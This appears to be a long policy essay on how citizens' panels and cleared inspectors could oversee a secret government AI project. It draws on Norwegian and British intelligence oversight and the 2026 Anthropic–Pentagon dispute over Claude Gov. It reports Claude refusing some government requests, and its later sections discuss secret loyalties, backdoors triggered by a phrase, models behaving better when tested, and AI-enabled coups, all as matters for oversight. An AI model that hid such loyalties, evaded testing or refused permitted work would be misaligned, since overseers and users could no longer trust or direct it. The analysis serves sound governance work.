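A trial jury answers a narrow question about the past, such as whether a defendant knowingly passed on protected information. A panel on a secret AI project might have to decide how much testing a model needs before the military may use it. Jurors who remain unconvinced can acquit because the prosecution bears the burden of proof. A panel has no such default unless its rules set one, and refusing to approve a model has its own risks if a rival is about to deploy one.

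Jurors also hear from two opposing sides. When prosecutors describe a secret document, a cleared defence lawyer may have read it too and can point out what they omitted. This protection is incomplete, as in the Rosen case, where the government wanted its own experts to see full documents and the defence's experts to see edited ones. A citizens' panel would usually have nobody present with both access to the project's files and a duty to contradict its managers. The organisers could appoint a cleared advocate to do this, but the advocate would need the right to see whatever the managers had seen.

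The judge supervises both sides and can penalise a government that withholds evidence. In one case about funding for Hamas, the judge heard evidence that the defence could not see, and drew inferences against the government to compensate. He compared this to a thumb on the scale in the defendant's favour. A panel could adopt a similar rule so that the project's managers could not withhold bad results without penalty. For example, if the project refused to disclose whether its model had passed a safety test, members could assume that the model had failed.

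A verdict also reveals very little, because jurors who say "guilty" do not have to explain which secret document persuaded them. A citizens' panel writes recommendations and gives its reasons, and both can expose the evidence. If the panel advised the project to stop work until the model could no longer break into power stations, readers would learn that it can. Officials would therefore have a legitimate reason to check the text before publication, but they could also use the check to remove criticism that had nothing to do with security.

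## Outsiders with clearance in intelligence oversight

Jurors who hear secret evidence do so for a single trial. Norway and Britain have also let outsiders into their intelligence agencies for months or years to judge how the agencies work in general, which is closer to what a citizens' panel on a secret AI project would have to do. But none of these outsiders were chosen by lot. The Norwegian parliament elected one group, and a think tank and a commissioner assembled the two British ones.

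### Norway's EOS Committee

The Norwegian parliament, the Storting, set up the EOS Committee in 1996 to oversee the country's intelligence, surveillance and security services. According to the State Administration Database, a commission of inquiry reported the same year that the security police had carried out widespread illegal surveillance of the political left, particularly in the 1960s and 1970s.

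The Storting elects the EOS Committee's seven members for up to four years and may re-elect each once. Sitting members of parliament and people who have worked for the services cannot serve. According to the committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026), the work takes about 20 per cent of a full-time job, or 30 per cent for the chair, and a permanent secretariat supports the members.

Most members of the EOS Committee are former politicians. The committee lists a chair who is a former justice and defence minister, a deputy who is also a former defence minister, two other former members of parliament, a judge and a computing professor. The seventh seat has been vacant since the end of September 2026. The ban on former staff therefore does not exclude former ministers who were responsible for the services.

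All members need the highest Norwegian and NATO clearances. The Storting's administration decides whether to grant them, and its presidium hears appeals, so the services cannot keep a critic out by refusing clearance.

Members can enter the services' premises, demand documents and search the computer systems directly, without telling the services what they searched for. Employees must give evidence if the Committee asks. A service that considers a demand excessive can only record a protest, which the Committee must include in its annual report. In 2025 the Committee carried out 18 inspections and opened 26 cases on its own initiative.

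Its powers have limits:

- It cannot see what the foreign intelligence service calls "particularly sensitive information", such as the names of human sources. In 2013 the Committee asked the Storting whether its full right of inspection should apply to that service, and in 2017 the Storting kept the restriction.
- It cannot demand the ministries' internal documents.
- It cannot give the services orders, and it does not review how effective they are.
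- In a crisis or war, a ministry can suspend its work until the Storting decides otherwise.

The power of suspension would be especially dangerous in a secret AI project, because a government that believed it was losing a race with a rival could easily call the situation a crisis.

The Committee's reports to the Storting must be unclassified, and the service that issued a piece of information decides whether it is classified. The Committee therefore sends each service the relevant passages before publication. It can ask for declassification, but the government's answer is binding. People who complain of surveillance learn only whether their complaint contained valid grounds for criticism.

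The Committee can also tell the Storting that it should see classified findings. The Committee wrote a secret report on the case of Frode Berg, a Norwegian whom Russia had jailed for spying. NewsInEnglish.no reported that the authorities did not let Berg or his lawyer read the report, and gave a special parliamentary committee access only after parliament demanded it.

#### The stored subject lines

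Norway's foreign intelligence service may copy communications that cross the border by cable. With a court's approval, the service can store metadata in bulk, including the sender, recipient and time of an email, for up to 18 months. It may store message content only in a targeted way, within limits a court sets in advance. The EOS Committee's *Special Report on unlawful data storage* (2025) describes how the service broke this rule by storing email subject lines with the metadata, even though a subject line such as "Your biopsy results" can reveal as much as the message.

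The error arose because parts of the system ran on bought software, and its design followed internet standards under which a subject line is not part of a message's content. An expert committee named after Olav Lysne, the computing professor who now sits on the EOS Committee, had already concluded that subject lines count as content.

In December 2024 the EOS Committee asked the service how it ensured that it stored only metadata. In January the service switched off a module that had been saving subject lines. In April it found two more through its own checks, but it did not fully stop the storage until about the start of September. It then deleted the whole dataset without counting the subject lines in it, so the scale of the breach is unknown. The Committee criticised the service for the unlawful storage and for doing too little to prevent it.

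The head of the service accepted the criticism and wrote that nobody had analysed the subject lines for intelligence purposes. He also wrote that the service's internal controls had found the problem. That may be true, but the Committee's question had arrived only weeks earlier and could have prompted the check. Members could follow the repairs closely because they and their staff have access cards and workstations inside the service.

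### Britain's Independent Surveillance Review

In March 2014, after Snowden's disclosures, Britain's deputy prime minister, Nick Clegg, announced an independent review of surveillance. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, ran the review, and its director led the panel. The twelve other members included three former heads of intelligence agencies: Jonathan Evans of MI5, John Scarlett of MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) and David Omand of GCHQ (which intercepts communications). The panel also included a philosopher, a historian, technology experts and Heather Brooke, an investigative journalist and trustee of the campaign group Privacy International.

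The panel had much weaker access than the EOS Committee. Because a think tank ran the review, the panel had no legal power to demand files. It visited each of the three agencies once, as well as the police and the National Crime Agency. It held seventeen evidence sessions and met internet companies, campaigners, lawyers and existing watchdogs. RUSI's *A Democratic Licence to Operate* (2015) lists no classified documents among its evidence, so the panel probably learned about secret work mainly from its visits.

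In *Mass surveillance*, Brooke (2015) recalls meeting the most resistance when she pushed for details of what the agencies were doing. She never found out, for example, whether they used health service data to build algorithms that predict who will commit crimes. She also thought it impossible to judge whether bulk surveillance worked, because only people with a stake in promoting it could see the data. She compared this to letting a drug company keep its clinical trials secret.

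#### Where the members disagreed

Several times, Brooke expected to write a minority report with one or two other members. They argued about when surveillance begins to affect privacy, who should approve it, and whether the agencies had obeyed the law.

The government and the agencies, much like Posner, held that a privacy issue arises only when a person looks at the material. Brooke thought that it arises when the material is collected. The panel adopted her position, and the three former agency heads endorsed it.

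She also wanted judges, not politicians, to approve surveillance. Most of the panel preferred a compromise in which judges would approve warrants in serious crime cases, and ministers would sign national security warrants, which a judge would review.

The most contested question was whether to give the agencies what Brooke calls a "clean bill of health". She thought the panel, in some of its assumptions, gave the benefit of the doubt to the people it was supposed to investigate. She and one or two others felt they had not seen enough to give any assurance. In the published text, the panel states that it had "seen no evidence" that the government knowingly acts illegally in intercepting private communications, a statement that could be true even if files it had not seen contained such evidence.

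#### What they recommended

The panel agreed on 20 recommendations, including these:

- The agencies should keep the power to collect data in bulk, with stronger safeguards and more detailed warrants.
- Parliament should replace several unclear surveillance laws with one comprehensive law.
- A single independent office should take over the work of three separate oversight bodies.
- The judges who oversee surveillance should have a legal right to refer suspected breaches to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about it.
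- The tribunal should be able to test the agencies' secret evidence, perhaps by appointing a special lawyer.

The panel also proposed ten tests for future surveillance laws. One is that necessary secrecy must not justify "a wider culture of secrecy". This rule would be useful for an AI project whose value parameters could mostly be public.

Parliament passed a new surveillance law in 2016, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) began work the next year as a single oversight body. A judge must now approve warrants for intrusive surveillance. An official review by the barrister David Anderson had already called for judges to authorise warrants, so the change cannot be credited to the panel alone.

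### The Technical Advisory Panel

IPCO has its own group of cleared outsiders, the Technical Advisory Panel. Its six members join inspections, look out for new technologies that the agencies might use, and advise the judges who approve warrants. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*, based on an interview with the panel's chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, reports that members have contracts for 20 days a year. In 2025 three of them were academics and three came from the defence industry or the intelligence services.

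The panel discusses which skills it lacks, and the commissioner chooses a new member on the chair's advice. Nobody can apply to join. Candidates must accept developed vetting, Britain's most intrusive background check.

The members have a narrower task than the RUSI panel, which argued about what the agencies should be allowed to do. Calder says her panel does not set policy. If an inspector suspects a problem but does not know how the technology works, a panel member can help phrase the question or understand the answer. Ordinary citizens would need similar help to question the engineers of a secret AI project.

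Such experts can help only when someone consults them. In January 2025 the commissioner reportedly approved a secret order against Apple, which responded by withdrawing its Advanced Data Protection service from Britain. Computer Weekly understands that the commissioner did not consult the panel before approving the order. IPCO neither confirms nor denies that the order exists.

Whoever grants clearance can block an oversight body's choice of staff, as happened when IPCO tried to hire a critic as its head of investigations. It chose Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law who had the support of former police and intelligence officers. MI5 complained that his work with privacy groups raised questions about whether he could be trusted with classified material, and the Home Office refused him clearance. A court found the refusal unfair, but IPCO had to abandon the appointment.

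Access to secrets does not always depend on security vetting. British judges of the High Court and above may see secret material without being vetted, because of the office they hold (Scott, 2019, *Hybrid institutions in the national security constitution*). Norway vets its overseers, but parliament's staff decide whether to clear them. If a secret project's own security officials vetted a citizens' panel, they could remove people like Kind before the panel met.

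### Whether overseers come to share the agencies' view

Political scientists call it capture when overseers start to serve the interests of the people they oversee, or simply to think like them. Capture doesn't require bribery or bad faith. Overseers of secret agencies are briefed on threats for years by people they come to like, and they can seldom discuss what they hear with anyone else.

Overseers can also move into government. In February 2025 the EOS Committee's chair, Astri Aas-Hansen, left to become justice minister, responsible for the police security service she had been overseeing. A chair who hopes for such a post has a reason to avoid making enemies in government. But Aas-Hansen was still chair when the Committee sent the letter that preceded its inquiry into subject lines, so the prospect of office evidently did not stop it from asking awkward questions.

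The number of critical findings is a poor measure of capture. An overseer can criticise many small errors while accepting everything important, and a vigilant one may find little wrong with an agency that obeys the law. A better test is whether overseers contradict an agency that disputes their view. The subject-line case is only moderate evidence of independence by this test, because the service agreed that it had broken the law.

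The EOS Committee describes a case in which Norway's foreign intelligence service used an intrusive method on a Norwegian citizen abroad. The service argued that an annual plan, approved by its head, gave it enough authority. The Committee disagreed and found that the head should have made a specific decision about that person.

Earlier cases also suggest independence. In 2019 the Committee found that the police security service was illegally collecting airline passenger data on about a million people, according to The Local's *Norway security services criticized for gathering data on airline passengers* (2019). It also reprimanded the service for registering members of parliament because they belonged to friendship groups (NewsInEnglish.no, 2020). The second case required less courage, because parliament elects the Committee.

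Cleared lawyers in Norway's courts seem to challenge the authorities much less. When the police security service asks a court for permission to use secret surveillance, the court appoints a lawyer to represent the target, without the target's knowledge. The Committee examined Oslo District Court's rulings in terrorism and counterintelligence cases over a limited period. The lawyers had no objection in 84 per cent of cases, objected to part of the request in 10 per cent and opposed it entirely in 6 per cent. None of their appeals succeeded. The requests may have been well founded, but lawyers who cannot speak to their clients also have little basis for challenging the police account. Appointing a cleared advocate to argue against a secret project's managers would therefore not guarantee a strong challenge to their claims.

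In Britain the evidence is more worrying. The Technical Advisory Panel has a legal power to demand information but has never used it, and Calder says its work depends on trust. She rejects the charge that the panel is too close to the agencies, arguing that its members are experts who do not represent anyone. This does not answer the charge, because former intelligence staff can be honest experts and still share their old colleagues' assumptions about how much intrusion is reasonable. The panel's advice on particular cases is mostly secret, so outsiders cannot check how often it contradicts an agency.

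Brooke's experience suggests that outsiders and insiders can influence each other. She accepted a report that endorsed bulk collection, while former agency heads accepted her view of privacy. But a critic's signature also makes a report more credible. Alistair Duff, a professor who commented on her article, called the result a typical "whitewash" and feared that others had misused her reputation as an advocate of openness.

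Most people chosen by lot would have no career in government or intelligence to protect, which would remove one cause of capture. But they would also know less at the start and might depend more on the agency's explanations. The experience of these three bodies cannot show which effect would be stronger.

#### What access lets overseers find

The best reply to the worry about capture is that outsiders without access would miss most of these errors. The people whose subject lines the Norwegian service stored could not have known to complain. Brooke makes the same point about Britain, where campaign groups that wanted to challenge surveillance in court had to rely on a whistleblower or guesswork. The Committee could also report a pattern that no single target or lawyer could have seen. Of the surveillance requests it examined, 91 per cent were for preventive work, although the law's drafters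 had meant such use to be very limited.

Access is much less useful when overseers depend on what an agency chooses to tell them. According to Computer Weekly, MI5 knew as early as 2015 and 2016 of serious problems with how it handled some of its data, and internal documents compared the problem areas to the "Wild West". MI5 did not tell the home secretary or its overseers. The RUSI panel visited MI5 in March 2015 and published its cautious assurance about interception that July. IPCO identified the deficiencies in late 2018 with the Technical Advisory Panel's help, and its inspectors spent 48 days at MI5 over four inspections in 2019. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully gathered and kept millions of people's private data.

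## An assembly without clearance that sets binding principles

The overseers in Norway and Britain needed security clearances because they examined what the agencies had already done. People who only write rules for a secret project may not need clearance. Someone doesn't need to know how many chips trained a government's model to decide that it must never help a general overthrow an elected parliament. One Project wants citizens to decide which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards are non-negotiable, while experts work out how to comply. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that questions about which values should govern AI are political as well as technical, so experts and politicians cannot answer them alone.

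One Project also notes that Congress does not approve individual military missions, and argues that an assembly need not approve individual classified operations either. The comparison supports having an assembly set general rules, but it overstates the assembly's power. Congress has committees that hear classified evidence, and it can cut funding if officials ignore it. An assembly without clearance could do neither unless a law authorized someone to do so on its behalf.

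### How a rule written in ignorance can fail

A principle can be empty if officials define its most important word in secret. Suppose the assembly decides that the model must refuse unlawful requests. Government lawyers would decide what is lawful, and their opinions could be classified. Something similar happened with an American law that let the government obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 revealed that a secret court had accepted that this allowed the bulk collection of phone records, which few people reading the law would have guessed. Members could reduce the danger by describing the forbidden act itself, such as searching the messages of people whom nobody suspects of a crime.

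A principle can also do harm in situations the assembly did not foresee. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a small example. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An assembly that wrote rules for a classified model might never hear of such refusals, and a refusal during a cyberattack could lead to deaths.

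Exceptions are the easiest way to defeat a principle. A rule that does not apply "where national security requires" exempts almost everything a secret project does. Even a narrow exception can defeat the principle if the project's managers decide when it applies and nobody outside learns how often they use it.

Before the final vote, officials could formally warn the members that a draft rule would cause serious damage for reasons the officials cannot disclose. A cleared inspector would read the evidence and say publicly whether it supported the warning, and the members would then keep, narrow or drop the rule. They would still be relying on one person's word, but that person would not work for the project. None of the mini-publics described so far has tried this, so it is hard to know whether members would trust the inspector's answer.

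### Six principles, and which secrets matter for each

The following classification is original analysis and does not come from a published proposal. It separates three ways in which a principle can depend on secrets:

- **Content:** members need hidden facts to write a sensible rule.
- **Application:** members can write the rule, but someone with access must work out what it requires in a particular case.
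- **Verification:** the rule is clear without hidden facts, which matter only for checking that the project obeys it.

Every principle for a secret project needs verification, so the table gives the earliest stage at which secrets matter.

| Principle | Where secrets first matter | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help anyone seize or keep power unlawfully | Verification | How the model answers such requests |
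| Never deceive the people who inspect the project | Verification | Whether the model's answers to inspectors are true |
| Do not conduct mass surveillance of the country's own residents | Application | Which data the agencies hold and how they search them |
| Do not kill without a person's approval until the model is reliable enough | Application | Test results and conditions in combat |
| Stop training when the model reaches a stated dangerous capability | Application | What the model can already do |
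| Spend at least 20 per cent of compute on safety | Content | How much compute there is and how much safety work could use |

The rule against seizing power needs careful wording, because anyone attempting a coup will claim to be acting lawfully. Without access to classified information, members could still list acts that the model must not assist, such as cancelling an election, defying a final court ruling or arresting legislators to prevent a vote. Anthropic's published constitution already tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

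A capability threshold is harder to set without clearance. Members can name the capability in public, such as shutting down a power grid without human help. But if the project had already passed that point, members would have unknowingly ordered an immediate halt, and the managers would have a strong incentive to interpret the threshold so that the model fell short of it. The rule should say what happens if the model has already crossed the threshold. It could also set different responses depending on how close a rival is, similar to the conditional questions a deliberative poll might include.

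Members are least able to choose the number in the compute rule, although that rule looks the most precise of the six. Suppose the project has 100,000 chips and its safety researchers have useful work for only 5,000. A 20 per cent minimum would reserve 20,000 chips, and managers would have to leave 15,000 idle or relabel other work as safety. Relabelling would be easy, since research that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it more useful. If the researchers could use 40,000 chips, the same minimum would be too low.

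OpenAI's experience shows that even a commitment with a clear number can go unmet. In July 2023 the company promised a new safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it. The reporters learned this from people familiar with the team's work. If the project had been classified, those people could have gone to prison for telling them.

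This classification favours the second design set out at the start, in which the assembly rules only on value parameters. That design would cover the first two principles completely and most of what matters in the next two, but it would leave the capability threshold and the compute rule to officials. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) object to such a limit because whoever accepts the public's input also controls the agenda and decides where input is welcome, so "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". They consider guardrails necessary but think the public must also decide whether it wants AGI at all.

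Their objection is strong, because a model can behave well even if the government should not have built it. But the first design, which lets the assembly rule on everything, would have members setting numerical thresholds without the facts they need. It would be better to divide the work on a single principle between the assembly and cleared technical experts. The assembly could require the project to have a stopping rule, name the dangers the rule must cover, and say what happens when the model reaches the threshold. The experts would then choose the tests and scores.

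### The dispute over Claude at the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is a real-world test of whether people can openly debate the values applied in classified work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

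#### What the two sides argued

The company defended its limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It defended its limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could have grave consequences. The surveillance argument is largely about what the law should forbid, while the weapons argument is about performance and so might no longer apply to a better model.

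Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic's leaders in February that their concerns were understandable but no supplier would have a veto over his department. He later wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department's position on the practical ground that commanders cannot be sure what a critical system will do if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

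Most of the government's case is about who should decide, not whether mass surveillance is acceptable. That is a good argument against letting a company decide, but a much weaker one against limits that a citizens' assembly proposes and a legislature enacts. If Congress banned a form of surveillance, "all lawful uses" would no longer include it. Assembly members are drawn by lot and are also unelected, so the government's objection would still apply unless elected representatives adopted their text.

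#### What could be argued in public

The two sides argued in interviews, essays and emails, and much of this material reached the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government filed its entire administrative record, the documents it relied on to justify its actions, on the court's public docket. The record includes months of emails in which Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and senior Pentagon official Emil Michael exchanged contract language. A citizens' assembly could have used these documents to compare the two positions and decide what the limits should be, without any member needing a clearance.

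Members would have had more trouble with the facts behind the positions. For example, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or its morality. The record also does not cover the department's own tests of Claude, which would have helped members judge whether the model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Even Anthropic could not see the prompts that the department gave Claude.

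An assembly could therefore have settled the surveillance question more easily than the weapons question. On weapons, it could have required human approval until an independent tester was satisfied with the model's reliability. It could also have banned autonomous killing outright, on the moral ground that a machine should never decide to kill, however reliable it proves in testing.

#### Limits in a contract and limits in a model

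Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so the company challenged him in two courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reproduces part of an April order from one of them, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The judges described Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses as the impetus for the designation.

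In August the other court, in California, ruled mostly for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. She also held that the first statute was aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, which has little in common with a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

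The courts also described the limits differently. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The appeals court pointed instead to restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The refusals that Lin discusses came from the commercial model at the public health agency. If the appeals court was referring to the same refusals, they are weak evidence about Claude Gov.

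This difference matters for any principle that citizens want a company to train into a model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second statute covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. The appeals court held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, whatever the company's motive. A company that trained an assembly's principle into a model for the government could therefore face the same treatment, unless a law required the principle. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not American companies that openly build in safety restrictions.

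Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, warning that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The law remains unsettled. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration urged the full court on November 18 not to rehear the case. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

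### Whether published specifications cover government models

Citizens can learn little about a secret model from a published specification that the developer wrote for a different one. When Anthropic published Claude's constitution in January 2026, it said the document was for its mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models did not fully fit it. Claude Gov is a separate line for national security users, so people cannot assume that the whole constitution applies to it.

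According to Lin, commercial Claude is protected by its training, safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and the usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of these protections. Its monitoring system records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Someone who had studied the public constitution would still not know which parts of it had shaped the model an intelligence analyst uses.

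OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a guide to how the models behind its products and programming interface should behave, which leaves open whether it fully governs a model adapted for a classified network. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon just as the department broke with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater" in a memorandum to his staff, which the news site The Information published. He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his opinion is not strong evidence. But the public has no good way to check his claim, because it cannot try the models on the classified network.

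An assembly's first rule should therefore require the project to publish a specification for the model that officials actually use and list every way it differs from the versions sold to the public. If a difference had to stay secret, the project could still list the principle it affected.

### What would make a principle binding

Contracts give weak protection against a determined government. In February Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. If the government runs a project itself, there might be no outside company to resist. The principles would therefore need to be in a statute. The legislature could promise beforehand to vote on the assembly's text unchanged, which would avoid the rewriting that frustrated the French climate convention. The rest of this arrangement is also original analysis,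 except where a source is named.

The statute would have to specify who can sue. Anthropic could sue because the government had damaged its business, but most people affected by a secret project would never learn that it had broken a rule. An inspector with security clearance and a legal right to sue could act for them, and a judge could hear any classified evidence in private.

A legislature could also make funding conditional on the principles by forbidding officials to spend public money on training or running a model that breaks one. Officials who approved such spending would then be breaking the law. Funding conditions can fail in secret programmes. In the 1980s Congress barred intelligence agencies from funding the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff secretly kept them supplied, partly with profits from arms sales to Iran. A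 funding condition for an AI project should therefore cover donated chips, private money and help from allied governments, and the inspector should be able to check the accounts.

The assembly would also have to write exceptions in advance, because nobody could consult a hundred citizens during a missile attack. Michael recalled that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line. The department found this unacceptable. The members might, for example, allow the project to suspend the surveillance rule for 14 days to find a nuclear weapon hidden in the country. The project would publish the wording of each exception and how many times it had used it, but keep details of the operations secret.

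Rost's *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (2026) is about AI systems that govern people, but its rule-of-law standard is also useful here. The standard requires general norms that authorities announce publicly and in advance, so a secret exception fails it. Rost also cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand. Each exception should therefore expire automatically, and the managers should not be able to renew it alone.

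A duty to give written reasons would restrain a secret project only if someone independent could read the evidence and reject the reasons. The statute in the California case required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to send Congress a discussion of the alternatives. Lin found only boilerplate statements in the record, and six identical notices to congressional committees that discussed no alternatives. The department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Yet the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation, for which Hegseth had also declared less intrusive measures unavailable.

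Finally, the project should have to return to the assembly in cases such as a request to change a principle, the discovery of a serious breach, or the use of an exception more often than the members expected. One Project says an assembly can produce policy in weeks, which is fast for a public body but slow for a project in a race. The existing rule should stay in force until the assembly answers, because otherwise managers could avoid the rule for weeks by asking to change it. Mixing former members with newly drawn ones would bring in some people who remember the original reasons and others who have no earlier decision to defend.

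### How to check that the project obeys

Officials could use a cryptographic hash to show that they have not secretly rewritten a model specification, without having to publish all of it. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 64 characters however long the file is. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

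The procedure could work like this:

1. The project completes its specification, including any classified annex, and adds a long random string to the file.
2. It publishes the unclassified text, the hash of the whole file and the date.
3. A cleared inspector later obtains the file that the engineers are using, calculates its hash and compares it with the published one.
4. The inspector reads the classified annex and reports publicly whether it contradicts any of the assembly's principles.

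The random string prevents guessing. Without it, if the annex differed from a standard text in only one number, a foreign agency could calculate the hash for every plausible number until it found a match.

If the hashes differ, someone has changed the file. If they match, the project still has the same document, but its engineers may have trained the model on something else. So the inspector would also need to check the training, including the prompts, the graded answers and any later stage that could weaken a principle.

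The model itself can also have a hash. Lin found that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic must replace the whole model to change it. An inspector could test a model, calculate its hash, and later make an unannounced visit to the classified network to check that the same model is running there. The hash would not reveal new instructions or access to new tools, which can change what the model does without changing its file, so the inspector should record those too.

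Only tests of the model's behaviour can show whether it follows a principle. The Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude before using it, by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier baselines. An inspector could use similar tests to check whether the model follows an assembly's principles. One prompt might call the detention of opposition legislators a public order exercise and ask the model to plan it. Members without clearance could draft many of these scenarios. The inspector would change the details and keep the final versions secret, so that engineers could not train the model to pass.

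Some simple statistics show how much a clean result proves. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of breaking a rule on each test, and the inspector runs *n* independent tests without seeing a failure. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at the 95 per cent confidence level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the model's failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 per cent. At that rate, if officials made a million similar requests, the model could break the rule about 1,000 times. That many failures might be tolerable for a rule about tone, but even one could be too many for a rule against helping with a coup.

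The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real requests. A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, and someone could train it to misbehave only when it receives a secret phrase. Michael raised a similar worry about Anthropic, warning that the department would be operating a "black box" that might have hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Citizens would have the same reason to worry about a model their own government had built.

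### Proposals for a national AGI project

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the most detailed case for worrying about who controls such a model. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Anyone planning a coup has so far needed soldiers and officials who were willing to take part. The paper describes three ways in which AI could change this:

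- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- People running an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty, which survives security tests and takes effect after deployment.
- A few people could keep exclusive access to superhuman abilities in fields such as weapons design, strategy and cyberattacks.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their systems with several stakeholders. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, strengthen oversight of the projects and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. An assembly without clearance could write the principles for government use, but the audits would require access to the model. Ordinary behavioural tests are also likely to miss a secret loyalty.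 Forethought's proposals therefore support having an assembly choose the rules, but they also make it clearer that the assembly would depend on inspectors.

Sharing access is especially difficult in a secret project, because security officials want as few people as possible to use the model. Another Forethought paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively opposes merging Western efforts into a single project, largely because this would concentrate power. If that is right, the assembly should be able to consider whether there should be a single project. Officials would probably want to decide that before inviting anyone to take part.

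Lazar and Pascal prefer a publicly funded alternative that serves the public interest and operates alongside private research. Public funding alone would not give the public control, since a secret military project would also be publicly funded. They also warn that research on automation suggests people are bad at supervising automated systems and stepping in at critical moments. This applies to inspectors, who may stop looking for failures after watching a model pass thousands of tests.

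One Project proposes a Global AI Assembly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Citizens' assemblies would set goals and limits, and a technical body accountable to them would turn these into standards. Governments would help enforce the standards by controlling the supply of advanced chips. But one of those governments might have its own secret project, and it would have little reason to cut off its own supply. One Project also cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66 per cent of Americans supported citizen panels that help to set AI rules. The poll is only weak evidence that people would support assemblies that bind classified projects, because that is a much larger role than helping to set rules.

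Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, would give groups with a stake in high-risk AI formal decision-making power, including vetoes. Their plan spends two years on preparation and pilot projects before any rules become mandatory, and takes six years to reach its final phase. A government racing to build AGI might succeed before the vetoes existed. They also concede that their framework has few ways to compel state actors who resist democratic oversight, which is a serious weakness when the state is building the model.

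## A panel of citizens with security clearance

In the third design, people drawn by lot would obtain security clearances, read classified files on the project and judge whether it was safe and lawful. An assembly without clearances would have to leave the files to an inspector. No American citizens' panel with such clearances appears to have existed. The version below is original analysis that applies existing rules on clearances and federal advisory committees.

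### From the lottery to the report

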